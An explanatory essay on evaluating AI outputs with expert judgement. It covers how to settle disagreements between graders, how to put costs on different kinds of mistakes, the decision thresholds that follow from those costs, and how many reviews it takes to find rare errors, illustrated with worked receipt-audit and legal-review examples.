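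A colleague could settle many of the disputes by pointing at the picture. The researchers also had three ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 where their majority grade differed from the final grade. In 36% of these, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20%, the dispute was over whether a mark was a sign of disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.

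Discussion also revealed that the specialists had been applying different rules. When grading a related condition, some had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, although the protocol's limit was one. A vote would have combined their answers despite this difference. The specialists also found that the official definitions did not clearly separate moderate from severe disease, and many disputes ended once they agreed on a more precise version.

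However, the same three people cast the votes and set the final standard, so the 88.1% measures how often discussion changed the panel's mind, not how often the change was right. One specialist's initial grades matched the final ones about as closely as the majority's did, and more closely than the other two specialists' did. That specialist may have been the most accurate of the three or the most persuasive. The panel discussed only photographs on which its members had differed, so any mistake that all three had made went uncorrected.

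Adjudication also made it easier for Krause and colleagues to see their model improve. The final version scored 0.986 against either standard, where 1 is perfect, but an intermediate version scored 0.978 against the majority vote and 0.960 against the adjudicated grades. If they had used only the majority vote, the researchers might have thought the last round of improvements hardly worthwhile. They also report that the score rose from 0.942 to 0.986 with the new model, but that increase is poor evidence for adjudication because the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a different design.

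Discussion takes a lot of expert time, so the researchers adjudicated only 3,737 of their development images, about 0.2% of the total, and used those to choose the model's settings. An organisation could similarly reserve discussion for its golden set.

### Double marking and a senior adjudicator

Two experts can mark each output independently, with a senior colleague deciding when they differ. If the two disagree on 225 of 1,000 outputs, about the rate in HealthBench, this takes 2,225 readings, compared with 3,000 for a vote among three experts. The decisions should also be more consistent, because one experienced person settles all the disputes. But the senior colleague never sees an output that both markers got wrong.

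Examiners have long experience with this problem. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews research on grading written legal answers, which are long and often have more than one defensible solution. In one German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each script, and the highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the professors' grades matched perfectly. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula for averaged grades, two professors would reach

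2 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.58) ≈ 0.73

and three would reach about 0.81. The second marker therefore adds the most.

Exam boards usually combine several safeguards. In *calibration*, markers practise on common scripts before grading begins so that they apply the same standard. During grading, the board includes scripts with known scores to find markers who have become stricter or more lenient. Two markers grade each answer independently, and an adjudicator resolves the differences. The new American bar exam uses this approach for its written answers. Nagl gives no figure for the separate effect of calibration or adjudication, so the case for them rests mainly on long practice.

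The two expert markers have to work without seeing each other's verdicts, because anchoring affects second markers too, according to evidence Nagl cites. An organisation that shows the second marker the first marker's verdict will record fewer disputes and may wrongly conclude that its rules are clear.

### Rewriting the rule

Clarifying the rule behind a disputed case can settle every similar case that follows, while a vote or a senior adjudicator settles only the case at hand. hamel.dev recommends that experts label the same examples independently and then meet to discuss their differences. They identify the part of the rubric that caused the disagreement and ask what rule would make the next such decision clear. After adding a definition, rule or example to the rubric, they relabel the affected cases. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

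Some direct evidence suggests that clearer rules help people agree. Nagl reports a German mock exam in which graders' marks were spread over 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 points with one, although the two figures come from different groups of graders. In a study of essays from the Thai bar exam, three examiners' agreement score was 0.36, but it was 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. The explicit parts may also have been easier to grade. Other research in the review found that shared criteria did not make law marking consistent unless markers also met to compare their grades.

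Google's RubricsTree replaces general criteria with specific ones (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Eight health researchers and engineers, led by a physician, reviewed about 4,000 questions that people had asked a health assistant. They wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, adding new ones where the existing criteria could not settle whether an answer was good. For each question, a model selects the relevant criteria and checks the answer against them. Agreement between the resulting grades and those of six human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an automated grader that used general principles.

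This figure measures how well an automated grader agrees with experts. It does not show that the experts agreed more with one another, so it is weak evidence that rewriting criteria resolves disputes between people. RubricsTree also changed how the system selects and weights criteria, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gain. Only one of the six experts was a physician, apparently the same one who led the writing of the criteria.

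Higher agreement does not always mean better verdicts. A rule to fail every answer that mentions a drug, for example, would produce near-perfect agreement but many wrong verdicts. Before adopting a new rule, the organisation should apply it to some past cases that nobody disputed and check whether it makes any of those verdicts worse.

It also has to treat old and new cases alike. German examiners must apply the same standard to every script, so Nagl recommends that an examiner who finds a flaw in a rubric issue a new version and regrade all the earlier scripts with it. A company that changes its rule on spouses' dinners needs to relabel the examples in its golden set, or it will mark its software wrong for following the current policy. It does not need to reopen last year's expense claims.

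### Keeping the split

All these procedures end with a single verdict, which discards some of what the experts said. Aroyo and Welty, and later Basile and colleagues, have argued that disagreement between annotators is information worth keeping. Suppose ten doctors judge two answers, and all ten pass the first but only six pass the second. A majority vote labels both "pass", even though four of the doctors would not have sent the second answer to a patient. An organisation that stores the votes can tell a unanimous pass from a disputed one, and can avoid marking its grader wrong for agreeing with a reasonable minority.

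Nagl reports some evidence for this view. When Guerdan and colleagues tested model graders on tasks with several defensible ratings, graders chosen for how well they matched forced single labels performed up to 31% worse. Nagl therefore recommends that a test accept a set of grades when more than one is defensible. In the Thai study, the examiners disagreed on points that the grading regulation did not cover, and 22 of 26 model graders gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible, so an organisation that relied on those graders would probably never learn of it.

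An organisation still has to act one way. The company either pays for the spouse's dinner or does not, and a doctor who is 60% in favour of a prescription must either write it or not. Letting each auditor follow their own view could also be unfair, because two employees with identical claims might get different answers.

This reply shows that the organisation needs a decision, but not that it should delete the votes. It can store the decision in one field and the individual verdicts in another. The software then follows the decision, and evaluators can report separately how well it does on cases where the experts were unanimous and cases where they were split. Storing the votes costs almost nothing once the experts have cast them. Collecting several verdicts per case is the main expense, and it makes little sense to do so for every routine case.

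### When a dispute is worth settling

Some disputes cost more to settle than they are worth. Suppose a company's auditors disagree about whether a scanned receipt is enough to reclaim tax. The question comes up 400 times a year, a wrong call costs $50 either way, and nobody has any idea who is right. If the company just picks an answer, it has an even chance of being wrong every time, so its expected loss is

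400 × $50 × 0.5 = $10,000 a year

A panel of tax specialists would charge $1,200 to settle the question. Even if the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, its ruling reduces the expected loss to $2,000, and after the fee the company saves $6,800 in the first year. Settling the question saves $20 per case, so the savings exceed the fee if the question comes up more than 60 times in a year.

The answer changes if the company has a good idea who is right. If it is 95% sure, its expected loss is only $1,000 a year, and even an infallible panel would not save enough in the first year to cover its fee. The company should then follow its best guess and record that it was a guess. The calculation also depends on how long the ruling will last. If a tax rule will change in three months, a ruling on it will apply to only about 100 cases.

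The company cannot be wrong in the same sense about a policy question such as the spouse's dinner. The harm comes from inconsistent decisions and repeated arguments, and the head of finance can end both in a few minutes.

### What to record

A decision can prevent later disputes only if people can find it. The record needs at least the decision, the reason for it, the person who owns it and a review date. An entry for the spouse's dinner might look like this.

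| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pay for a client's spouse at dinner if the client invited them. Do not pay for an employee's spouse. |
| Reason | Refusing would embarrass the client, and such dinners are rare. |
| Owner | Head of finance |
| Review | 1 October 2027, or earlier if the travel policy changes |
| Original verdicts | Three auditors would have rejected the claim and two would have approved it. |

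The reason matters most when a new case does not quite fit the rule. If a client brings a business partner instead of a spouse, an auditor who knows why the company made the rule can work out that the company should probably pay. Staff can ask the owner when they have questions, and the review date prevents a temporary compromise from becoming permanent just because everybody has forgotten where it came from.

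Nagl suggests another useful field for exam records, showing whether the examiner corrected a misapplied criterion, changed the rubric, or made a reasoned decision about one script. The same labels would help a company decide what to do next. If an auditor misread the policy, the company only has to correct that claim. If the company has changed the policy, it also has to update its instructions and relabel its golden set. And if the head of finance made a single exception for an important client, the company should keep that case out of the golden set, or its software may start making the exception for everybody.

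## Putting a price on different mistakes

Once an organisation has settled which answers are right, it can count how often its model is wrong. The count is a poor guide to what to fix first, because a misspelt shop name and a missed fraudulent claim each add one error to the total. The organisation also needs to know what each kind of mistake costs.

### How often, how costly and how noticeable

The loss from one kind of error depends on three quantities:

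expected loss = number of errors × share that nobody catches × loss from each uncaught error

Beck and colleagues found that reviewers miss some kinds of error far more often than others. The table below combines the miss rates from their experiment with invented costs.

| Error | Number made | Share missed | Loss if missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 100 | 18% | $200 | $3,600 |
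| Misapplied rule | 100 | 69% | $100 | $6,900 |

The misapplied rules do nearly twice as much damage, although each one costs half as much.

Some severity scales measure how hard an error is to notice instead of what it costs. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) presents one for software that turns images of text into editable text. A reader can work out the right word from "strategicallv" but has no way to tell that anything is wrong when the software copies the agency acronym AGFD as ACFD. The usual error count weights the two mistakes equally. The highest of the scale's five levels is for false text that reads perfectly and gives no sign of a mistake.

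Such a scale suits text that nobody will compare with the original, but it is a poor measure of consequences, since a wrong name in a folk tale can score as high as a wrong dose in a prescription. The physicians at Davis separated harm from noticeability by scoring the harm an error could do if nobody caught it. An organisation can then multiply that score by the chance of missing the error without counting noticeability twice.

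### The cost table and the threshold for acting

A *cost table* lists an organisation's loss for each combination of the action it takes and the facts of the case. For a hypothetical company that audits receipts, OpenAI assumes that an audit costs about $2 and that failing to audit a receipt that needed it costs $30 on average.

| | Receipt needs an audit | Receipt is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Audit it | $2 | $2 |
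| Let it through | $30 | $0 |

Let *p* be the probability that a particular receipt needs an audit. Auditing it costs $2 either way, and letting it through costs an average of $30 × *p*. The company should therefore audit when

30 × *p* > 2, or *p* > 1/15 (about 6.7%)

OpenAI does not state this rule, but it follows from the two prices. Under it, the company would audit many receipts that are probably fine. If a receipt has a 10% chance of needing an audit, letting it through costs $3 on average, which is more than the $2 an audit costs.

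The same reasoning works for any decision between acting and not acting. If *a* is the extra loss from acting when there was no need, and *m* is the extra loss from failing to act when there was, the organisation should act when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

For the receipts, *a* is $2 and *m* is $28, because a necessary audit would have cost $2 anyway. This gives 2/30, or 1 in 15 again.

The $30 is an average, so a single threshold will not suit every receipt. If missing a problem with a conference booking would cost $300, the company should audit the booking when the probability of a problem exceeds 1 in 150.

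The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. About one in ten of the receipts that the software gives a 10% chance of needing an audit should turn out to need one. Ramp complains that models give 70 or 80% almost regardless of the case, which is a good reason to check this before relying on a threshold.

### A million receipts

OpenAI's hypothetical company processes a million receipts a year, and 5% of them need an audit. Its existing process relies on people and costs $0.20 per receipt. It catches 97% of the receipts that need an audit and wrongly flags 2% of those that do not. A wrongly flagged receipt is a *false positive*, and a missed one is a *false negative*.

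| Item | Number | Price | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary audits (97% of 50,000) | 48,500 | $2 | $97,000 |
| Unnecessary audits (2% of 950,000) | 19,000 | $2 | $38,000 |
| Missed audits (3% of 50,000) | 1,500 | $30 | $45,000 |
| Processing | 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $200,000 |
| Total | | | $380,000 |

Even perfect decisions would require 50,000 audits, costing $100,000. The company's mistakes therefore cost $80,000 a year, much less than it spends on processing.

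Choosing which receipts to audit requires some way of telling them apart. Auditing all of them would cost $2 million, and auditing none would cost $1.5 million in missed problems. Auditing none is cheaper because 5% of receipts have problems, which is below the 6.7% at which the two options would cost the same.

The annual cost for any other system is

$100,000 + $1,900,000 × false positive rate + $1,400,000 × false negative rate + processing

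A one-percentage-point increase in the false positive rate costs $19,000, while the same increase in the false negative rate costs $14,000, even though each missed audit costs far more than an unnecessary one. This is because receipts that don't need an audit outnumber those that do by 19 to 1, so a small increase in the false positive rate affects many more receipts.

The formula also shows how much accuracy the company could give up for a cheaper process. OpenAI expects its model to cost about one cent per receipt, which would save $190,000 on processing. If the model's false positive rate stayed at 2%, it could miss up to about 16% of the receipts that need an audit and still cost less overall.

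The prices also show which errors are worth fixing. OpenAI's first version got 85% of merchant names wrong, a higher error rate than for any other item it extracted. Most of the errors were differences in capitalisation or how the name was written, such as "Shell Gasoline" for "Shell Oil #2144". None of them affected an audit decision, so in this model they cost nothing. A company that used the names to look for duplicate claims would have to price them differently.

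The software also missed about half of the handwritten X marks that tell the company to audit a receipt. About half of those misses led it to skip a necessary audit, and the rest made no difference because the receipt broke another rule as well. If 1% of receipts carry an X, the annual cost is

10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $30 = $75,000

The company would save $5,000 on the 2,500 missed audits, so the net loss is $70,000. An engineer who looked only at error rates would have started with the merchant names.

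### What 20 receipts can show

OpenAI tested its first version on 20 receipts, of which eight needed an audit and 12 did not. It reports two false negatives and two false positives, and estimates that these rates would cost the company $375,000 a year in missed audits and $475,000 in unnecessary ones. The first figure is right:

2/8 × 50,000 × $30 = $375,000

The second appears to be a mistake, because two false positives among 12 give

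2/12 × 950,000 × $2 ≈ $317,000

Three false positives would have given exactly $475,000.

A bigger problem is that 20 receipts are far too few. With two misses among eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 3% to 65%, so missed audits could cost between about $48,000 and $980,000 a year. At the lower end, the software would find receipts to audit about as well as the existing process.

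In such a small test, each error changes the estimate substantially. One more miss adds $175,000 a year, and one more false positive adds about $158,000. Later in the same example, OpenAI counts only one error of each kind, without explaining the change, and estimates that the software would cost $63,000 a year more than the existing process. With two of each, the extra cost would be almost $400,000 a year.

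OpenAI then tries a cheaper model and finds one false positive and no misses, which would save the company about $119,000 a year. It says it does not quite believe this result, because the real miss rate will be above zero. A model that missed 30% of the receipts needing an audit would still catch all eight of them about 6% of the time.

OpenAI correctly applies separate error rates to receipts that need an audit and receipts that don't. Those that need one make up 40% of the test but only 5% of the company's work, so multiplying the overall error rate by a million receipts would have greatly exaggerated the number of missed audits. A larger test would need hundreds of receipts that require an audit, and these are expensive to find because only one in twenty receipts requires one.

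### Harms without a price

Some errors, such as an instruction to take aspirin that the doctor never gave, have no obvious price. An organisation can ask experts to rate these errors on a severity scale. The ratings put the errors in order, but the organisation still has to decide how much weight to give each level of severity before adding them up.

Suppose that, in the same 100 consultations, one AI scribe makes ten errors of severity 1 and another makes two errors of severity 4. If an error's weight equals its severity, the totals are 10 and 8, and the second scribe looks better. If the experts' ratings stay the same but the weight doubles at each level, an error of severity 4 counts for 8, so the totals are 10 and 16, and the first scribe looks better.

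Translation has an established way of making this choice explicit. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), reviewers mark each faulty passage, record the type of error and give it a severity, which determines its weight in the score. If a translation agency counts a clumsy phrase as 1 and a reversed meaning as 5, it treats five clumsy phrases as equal to one reversed meaning, and a client can accept or dispute that ratio.

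Weighting by severity doesn't always improve an overall score. Nguyen and Zang had a language model rate the severity of copying errors and compared its ratings with those of human readers in English, Vietnamese and Chinese. The ratings worked well for deciding which errors to check first. The 10% of errors that the model rated most severe contained 81 to 92% as much damage as the readers' top 10%. When errors were sorted by the usual error rate, the figure was only 29 to 55%.

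For whole transcriptions, however, a simple error count matched or beat the severity score once the researchers ignored differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters. The count's correlation with readers' ratings was 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese, compared with 0.89, 0.87 and 0.76 for the severity score. An organisation might therefore start by leaving out harmless errors, as OpenAI's company could with its merchant names, and then check whether the rest still need weights.

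### Costs from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two mistakes is worse than to say how bad each one is. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to assign costs to wrong answers on 15,000 questions. Half come from existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The rest have missing information, false premises or similar problems, so a model should decline to answer them.

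The researchers used *best-worst scaling*. A judge sees four questions and picks the one on which a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one on which it would do the least. Language models did the judging, on 18,750 sets of four. A statistical model then gave each question a value *η* that is higher the more often judges considered it the more harmful, and the researchers converted this to a cost:

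*L* = 2 × e^(*η* − median *η*)

A model earns 1 point for a correct answer or a justified refusal, loses *L* points for a wrong answer, and loses 2 points for refusing a question it could have answered. The penalty *L* varies by question, from 0.07 to about 105, with a median of 2.

These values give another threshold. If the model's answer to an answerable question has probability *p* of being right, then answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and refusing is worth −2. The model should answer when

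*p* ≥ (*L* − 2) / (1 + *L*)

The software should answer only if it is at least 50% sure when *L* is 5, and 97% sure when *L* is 100. When *L* is 2 or less, the threshold is zero or below, so a wild guess is never worse than refusing. Half of the questions in the set that don't call for a refusal have an *L* of 2 or less, and few organisations would want their software to guess so freely.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models and combined each model's results into a score from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini refused 92% of the questions it should have refused, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 62%, and Gemini scored higher overall, at 0.82 against 0.73. Accuracy on answerable questions is therefore not enough to choose a model. The result doesn't show how much it matters to penalise some mistakes more than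 others, because a score that gave every wrong answer the same penalty might also have favoured the model that refused more often.

Ranking answers by the models' stated confidence raised the score in every comparison the researchers made. Asking four models to consider the risk of each question before answering was less reliable. It helped two of them a good deal and the other two hardly at all, so an organisation that knows what different mistakes cost it should probably state those costs in the instructions.

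To check the costs, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparison on 1,500 of the questions. The correlation between their ranking and the models' was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The students also agreed with the models on the order of questions within the same source, so the result does not depend only on broad differences between subjects such as medicine and trivia. But the students were not specialists in every field covered. All the judges imagined an ordinary adult relying on the answer, whereas an error may cost much less in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription.

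A more basic problem is that comparisons show how consistently judges consider one error worse than another, not how much worse it is. If judges said 99 times out of 100 that losing $101 is worse than losing $100, this method would make the $101 loss 99 times as costly. The rankings may be sound, but an organisation should not use the costs as prices before checking at least a few of them against real losses.

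### Models with the same error rate

Two models can make the same number of errors but do very different amounts of damage. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) looked for such differences among 21 open-weight models. Each model answered 10,000 questions, and other models scored the severity of the errors from 0.5 for a trivial imprecision to 4 for a major fabrication, such as an invented court case.

Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula from the study of earthquakes:

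log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *b* × *m*

Here *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*. If *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A lower *b* means serious errors make up a larger share of the total.

Wang's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B, which were both wrong on 58.6% of the questions. The error counts do not show that DeepSeek's errors were more dangerous, although its lower *b* (0.66, against 1.12 for Ministral) suggests that they were. Per million answers, each model made about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or more, and DeepSeek made fewer of severity 2 or more (about 69,000, against 100,000). The two values of *b* are also hard to compare, because Wang fitted them over different ranges. In the full results, DeepSeek's value covers errors of every severity, while Ministral's covers only those scored 2.5 or higher.

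Other pairs of models support the general claim better. Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B both had error rates of about 59%, but Mistral made about 7,600 errors of severity 3 or more per million, compared with about 3,300 for Qwen. Wang found 58 pairs of similarly accurate models whose numbers of such errors differed by more than chance would explain. For an organisation choosing between models, these error counts are easier to use than *b*.

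Three expert raters scored 519 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and their ranking of 15 models by *b* had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking based on the model judges' scores. But the model judges were too harsh. An expert reviewed 340 errors that they had scored 2 and considered 33.5% of them correct or only trivially imprecise, compared with 13.7% for human raters. The model judges had penalised correct answers for caveats, rounding, or calling a ruler a king instead of an emperor.

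In a smaller check of 100 answers, the judges caught every error that a human rater scored 2.5 or more, but only 18% of the answers they scored that high belonged in that range. An organisation could use such a judge to choose answers for an expert to review, but its count of serious errors would be several times too high. The judges' harshness also varied between 15% and 55% depending on whose answers they were scoring, and this variation could distort comparisons too.

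Wang's scale also measures the kind of mistake more than its consequences. An invented book in an answer to a trivia question can score 4, while a wrong number in a dosage might score 2. An organisation using the scale would have to add its own judgement of each error's likely consequences.

### How bad the losing work is

The largest test of models on professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), relies on experts' preferences. It contains 1,320 tasks collected from people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

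Two experts agreed on which piece of work was better 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50%, so the experts beat chance by about 21 points and the grader by about 16, a larger relative difference than the raw rates suggest. The researchers recommend human experts for grading.

A preference for one piece of work doesn't show whether the other was usable, so the researchers had more experts rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. These experts rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning that using it could have done real harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They rated another 26% unusable. They preferred GPT-5's version after all in 23% of cases, and found most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human's.

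Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what a company could save by trying the model first. A professional needs $361 worth of time for the average task, and $86 worth to review the model's attempt. Since GPT-5's work beat the human's 39% of the time, the average cost of trying the model once and redoing the task if necessary is

$86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $306

This saves about $55 a task, but the researchers point out that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Their other figures imply that if 3% of the losing work is catastrophic, at most 1.8% of all GPT-5's work is. If reviewers missed one in ten of these mistakes, the saving would disappear if each missed mistake cost more than about $30,000, which is plausible for a wrong diagnosis but not for an error in most slide decks.

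In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals on 47.6% of tasks. In an update of *GDPval* that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues presented in 2026, the best model scored about 74%, and newer models have come out since. The update does not include a new figure for catastrophic work, so we can't tell from it whether the remaining failures have become milder or only less frequent.

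### When the weights are guesses

These prices may be little more than guesses. OpenAI acknowledges that people often avoid putting numbers on mistakes because they are unsure of the figures, and advises making a best guess and refining it later. An organisation can also test whether a better guess would change its decision.

Suppose OpenAI's company is comparing its existing process with the software that made one error of each kind in the test. The table below shows each option's total annual cost for different guesses at the cost of a missed audit.

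| Cost of a missed audit | Existing process | Software |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $350,000 | $318,000 |
| $17 | $361,000 | $362,000 |
| $30 | $380,000 | $443,000 |
| $60 | $425,000 | $631,000 |

The software is cheaper if a missed audit costs less than about $17, and the existing process is cheaper above that. The finance team only has to agree that the cost is well above $17, not that it is $30. If the team thinks it is close to $17, the choice hardly affects the total, and the company can decide on other grounds. With only 20 test receipts, the error rates are a bigger concern than the price of a missed audit.

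Lei and colleagues did a similar check on the penalty for needless refusals. Their ranking of the 20 models changed little for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but substantially from 16 upwards. An organisation that can easily pass refused questions to a member of staff should therefore choose a different model from an organisation that cannot.

A check of this kind can also be too easy to pass. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) score technical support answers at Dell. A model grader marks each answer on eight qualities, and the total is an average weighted according to the organisation's tolerance for risk. Avoiding invented claims has a weight of 0.20, and keeping commands and error codes intact has 0.10. They report that the same model still came first on long queries with two other sets of weights. But that model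 had scored higher on all eight qualities, so no set of weights could have changed the result.

Short queries are a better test because each model led on some qualities. Overall, gpt-oss-120b led by 0.735 to 0.720, but Llama-3.3-70B invented fewer claims. By the published averages, Llama would come first if avoiding invented claims had a weight above about 0.37 and the other weights were reduced in proportion. A company most worried about invented instructions might reasonably choose such a weight. It would still need more data before choosing a model, because the difference between the two on short queries was small enough to be due to chance.

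A weighted average lets good qualities make up for bad ones, and varying the weights will not reveal this fault. At Dell, an answer with a corrupted command loses at most 0.10 points, so it could score 0.90 even if the command deleted a customer's files. For errors like this, a company can set a separate limit that no other quality can offset. Chhabra and colleagues compared their grader with two experts on 60 answers, and it matched the experts' majority on 84 to 91% of yes-or-no questions about three of the qualities. They did not ask the experts how serious each failure was, so the weights remain the organisation's own judgement.

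### Who bears the cost

OpenAI's example counts only the company's own costs. An employee whose valid claim goes to audit has to answer questions and wait for the money. If that costs the employee $5, an unnecessary audit costs $7 in total, and the threshold becomes

7 / (7 + 28) = 20%

The company would then audit a receipt only if it had at least a one in five chance of needing an audit, instead of one in fifteen. Its accounts would look slightly worse, but the company and its employees together would be better off.

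The difference can be much larger when a mistake harms a client or patient. Suppose a health insurer uses software to decide whether to pay for a $1,000 scan. Paying for an unnecessary scan costs the insurer $1,000. Wrongly refusing a necessary one might cost it only $250, for handling the appeal. By its own costs, the insurer should pay only if the probability that the scan is necessary exceeds

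1,000 / (1,000 + 250) = 80%

If the harm to the patient brings the cost of a wrong refusal to $9,000, the threshold falls to 10%. For a patient with a 50% chance of needing the scan, the two cost tables lead to opposite decisions, even though the software estimates the probability equally well in both cases.

An organisation can make this visible by giving each affected group its own column in the cost table. Somebody still has to decide how to weight each column, and experts in the work have no special authority over that. A doctor can say how likely a delayed scan is to harm a patient, but the insurer's managers and its regulator have to decide how much the insurer should spend to prevent that harm.

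## What it costs to find the errors that matter

Serious mistakes are often rare, so an expert may read hundreds of sound outputs before finding a bad one. The edit log is little help, because an output may have been left unchanged only because nobody read it.

### How many reviews it takes to see one error

Suppose a model makes a serious error in one output in 1,000. An expert who reviews *n* outputs at random has a 0.999ⁿ chance of finding no errors at all. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the organisation needs

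0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

At ten minutes each, 2,995 reviews take about 500 hours, or three months of one person's working time.

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives approximately the number of random reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If reviewers check 3,000 random cases and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000.

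Finding an error is much easier than measuring how common it is. If the 2,995 reviews turned up three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000 reviews.

### What a flagging tool leaves behind

Now suppose that software flags 5% of the outputs as suspicious, and that these contain 80% of the errors. In 100,000 outputs with 100 errors, the 5,000 flagged outputs contain 80 of them. That is an error rate of 1.6%, so the calculation becomes

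log 0.05 / log 0.984 ≈ 186

| | Outputs | Errors | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100,000 | 100 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| Flagged | 5,000 | 80 | 186 | 31 hours |
| Unflagged | 95,000 | 20 | about 14,200 | 2,370 hours |

Reading every flagged output would take 833 hours and turn up 80 errors, or about ten hours per error. Finding the other 20 would mean reading the 95,000 unflagged outputs, at nearly 800 hours per error.

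An organisation that reviews only the flagged outputs cannot know what share of the errors its tool catches. Its reviewers might find 80 errors among the flagged outputs. That is 80% of all the errors if the unflagged outputs contain another 20, but only 29% if they contain another 200.

Reviewers can tell these cases apart by checking a random sample of unflagged outputs. In a sample of 3,000, they would find 0.6 errors on average if 20 remained, and 6.3 if 200 did. If they found none, the organisation could be 95% confident that at most about 95 errors remained, and so that the tool had caught at least 46% of all errors. This is a weak guarantee for 500 hours of work, but the flagged outputs alone provide none. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites 1983 research showing that checks which depend on an initial screen produce biased estimates unless the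 analysis allows for the screening.

### The discard pile in legal review

Lawyers who must hand over relevant documents face the same problem on a larger scale. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software helps them decide which documents to read, and the rest go into a discard pile. In an *elusion test*, the lawyers read a random sample of that pile and count how many of the sampled documents are relevant. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from the professional association ACEDS, explains that elusion tests are replacing other checks partly because those checks become burdensome when relevant documents are rare.

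One popular sample size is 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that a sample of this size can estimate the proportion of relevant documents in a collection to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. It also describes the field as having an "odd fixation" on the number.

Even a small share can mean a lot of missed documents. Suppose the lawyers have found 10,000 relevant documents and discarded a million others, and a sample of 2,399 from the discard pile contains 12 relevant ones. The pile is then about 99.5% clean, but it probably contains 5,000 relevant documents. The review's *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is therefore

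10,000 / (10,000 + 5,000) ≈ 67%

With only 12 relevant documents in the sample, true recall could be from about 53% to 79%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for grossly exaggerating how accurately such samples can estimate recall.

The lawyers also misjudge some of the documents they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 documents they marked relevant are irrelevant, and they rejected another 2,000 that are relevant. Recall is then 8,000 out of 15,000 relevant documents, or 53%. ACEDS therefore recommends also sampling the documents the lawyers marked relevant and the ones they rejected. A company could likewise have a second expert re-read some of the flagged outputs that the first one passed.

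### When another review stops paying

An organisation should keep reviewing as long as the next review avoids more expected loss than it costs:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the output contains an error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the review. Reviewers should start with the output that has the highest expected loss, which may not be the one that looks most suspicious. For example, an output with a 1% chance of losing $20,000 (an expected loss of $200) should be reviewed before one with a 10% chance of losing $500 (an expected loss of $50).

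If an expert's time costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10. The table below shows how much an error must cost for each review to pay for itself.

| Output to review | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | $625 | $1,042 |
| Flagged, and passed by one reviewer | Never worthwhile | $2,579 |
| Unflagged | $47,500 | $79,167 |

When reviewers miss errors, each review is worth less, but a second review becomes worth considering. If a reviewer who catches 60% of errors passes a flagged output, the chance that it contains an error falls from 1.6% to about 0.65%, which is still 30 times the chance for an unflagged output. A company whose errors cost $5,000 each should have its flagged outputs read twice, assuming the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

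Samples are also less informative when reviewers miss errors. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, they need about 5,000 random reviews instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of noticing at least one.

Sampling unflagged outputs can be worthwhile as a test of the flagging tool, even though it fails this rule because each $10 review avoids only about 63 cents of loss. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the tool misses 200 errors a year instead of 20. The extra 180 errors would cost $900,000, so finding and fixing the fault could be worth up to $90,000 on average, compared with $30,000 for a sample of 3,000.

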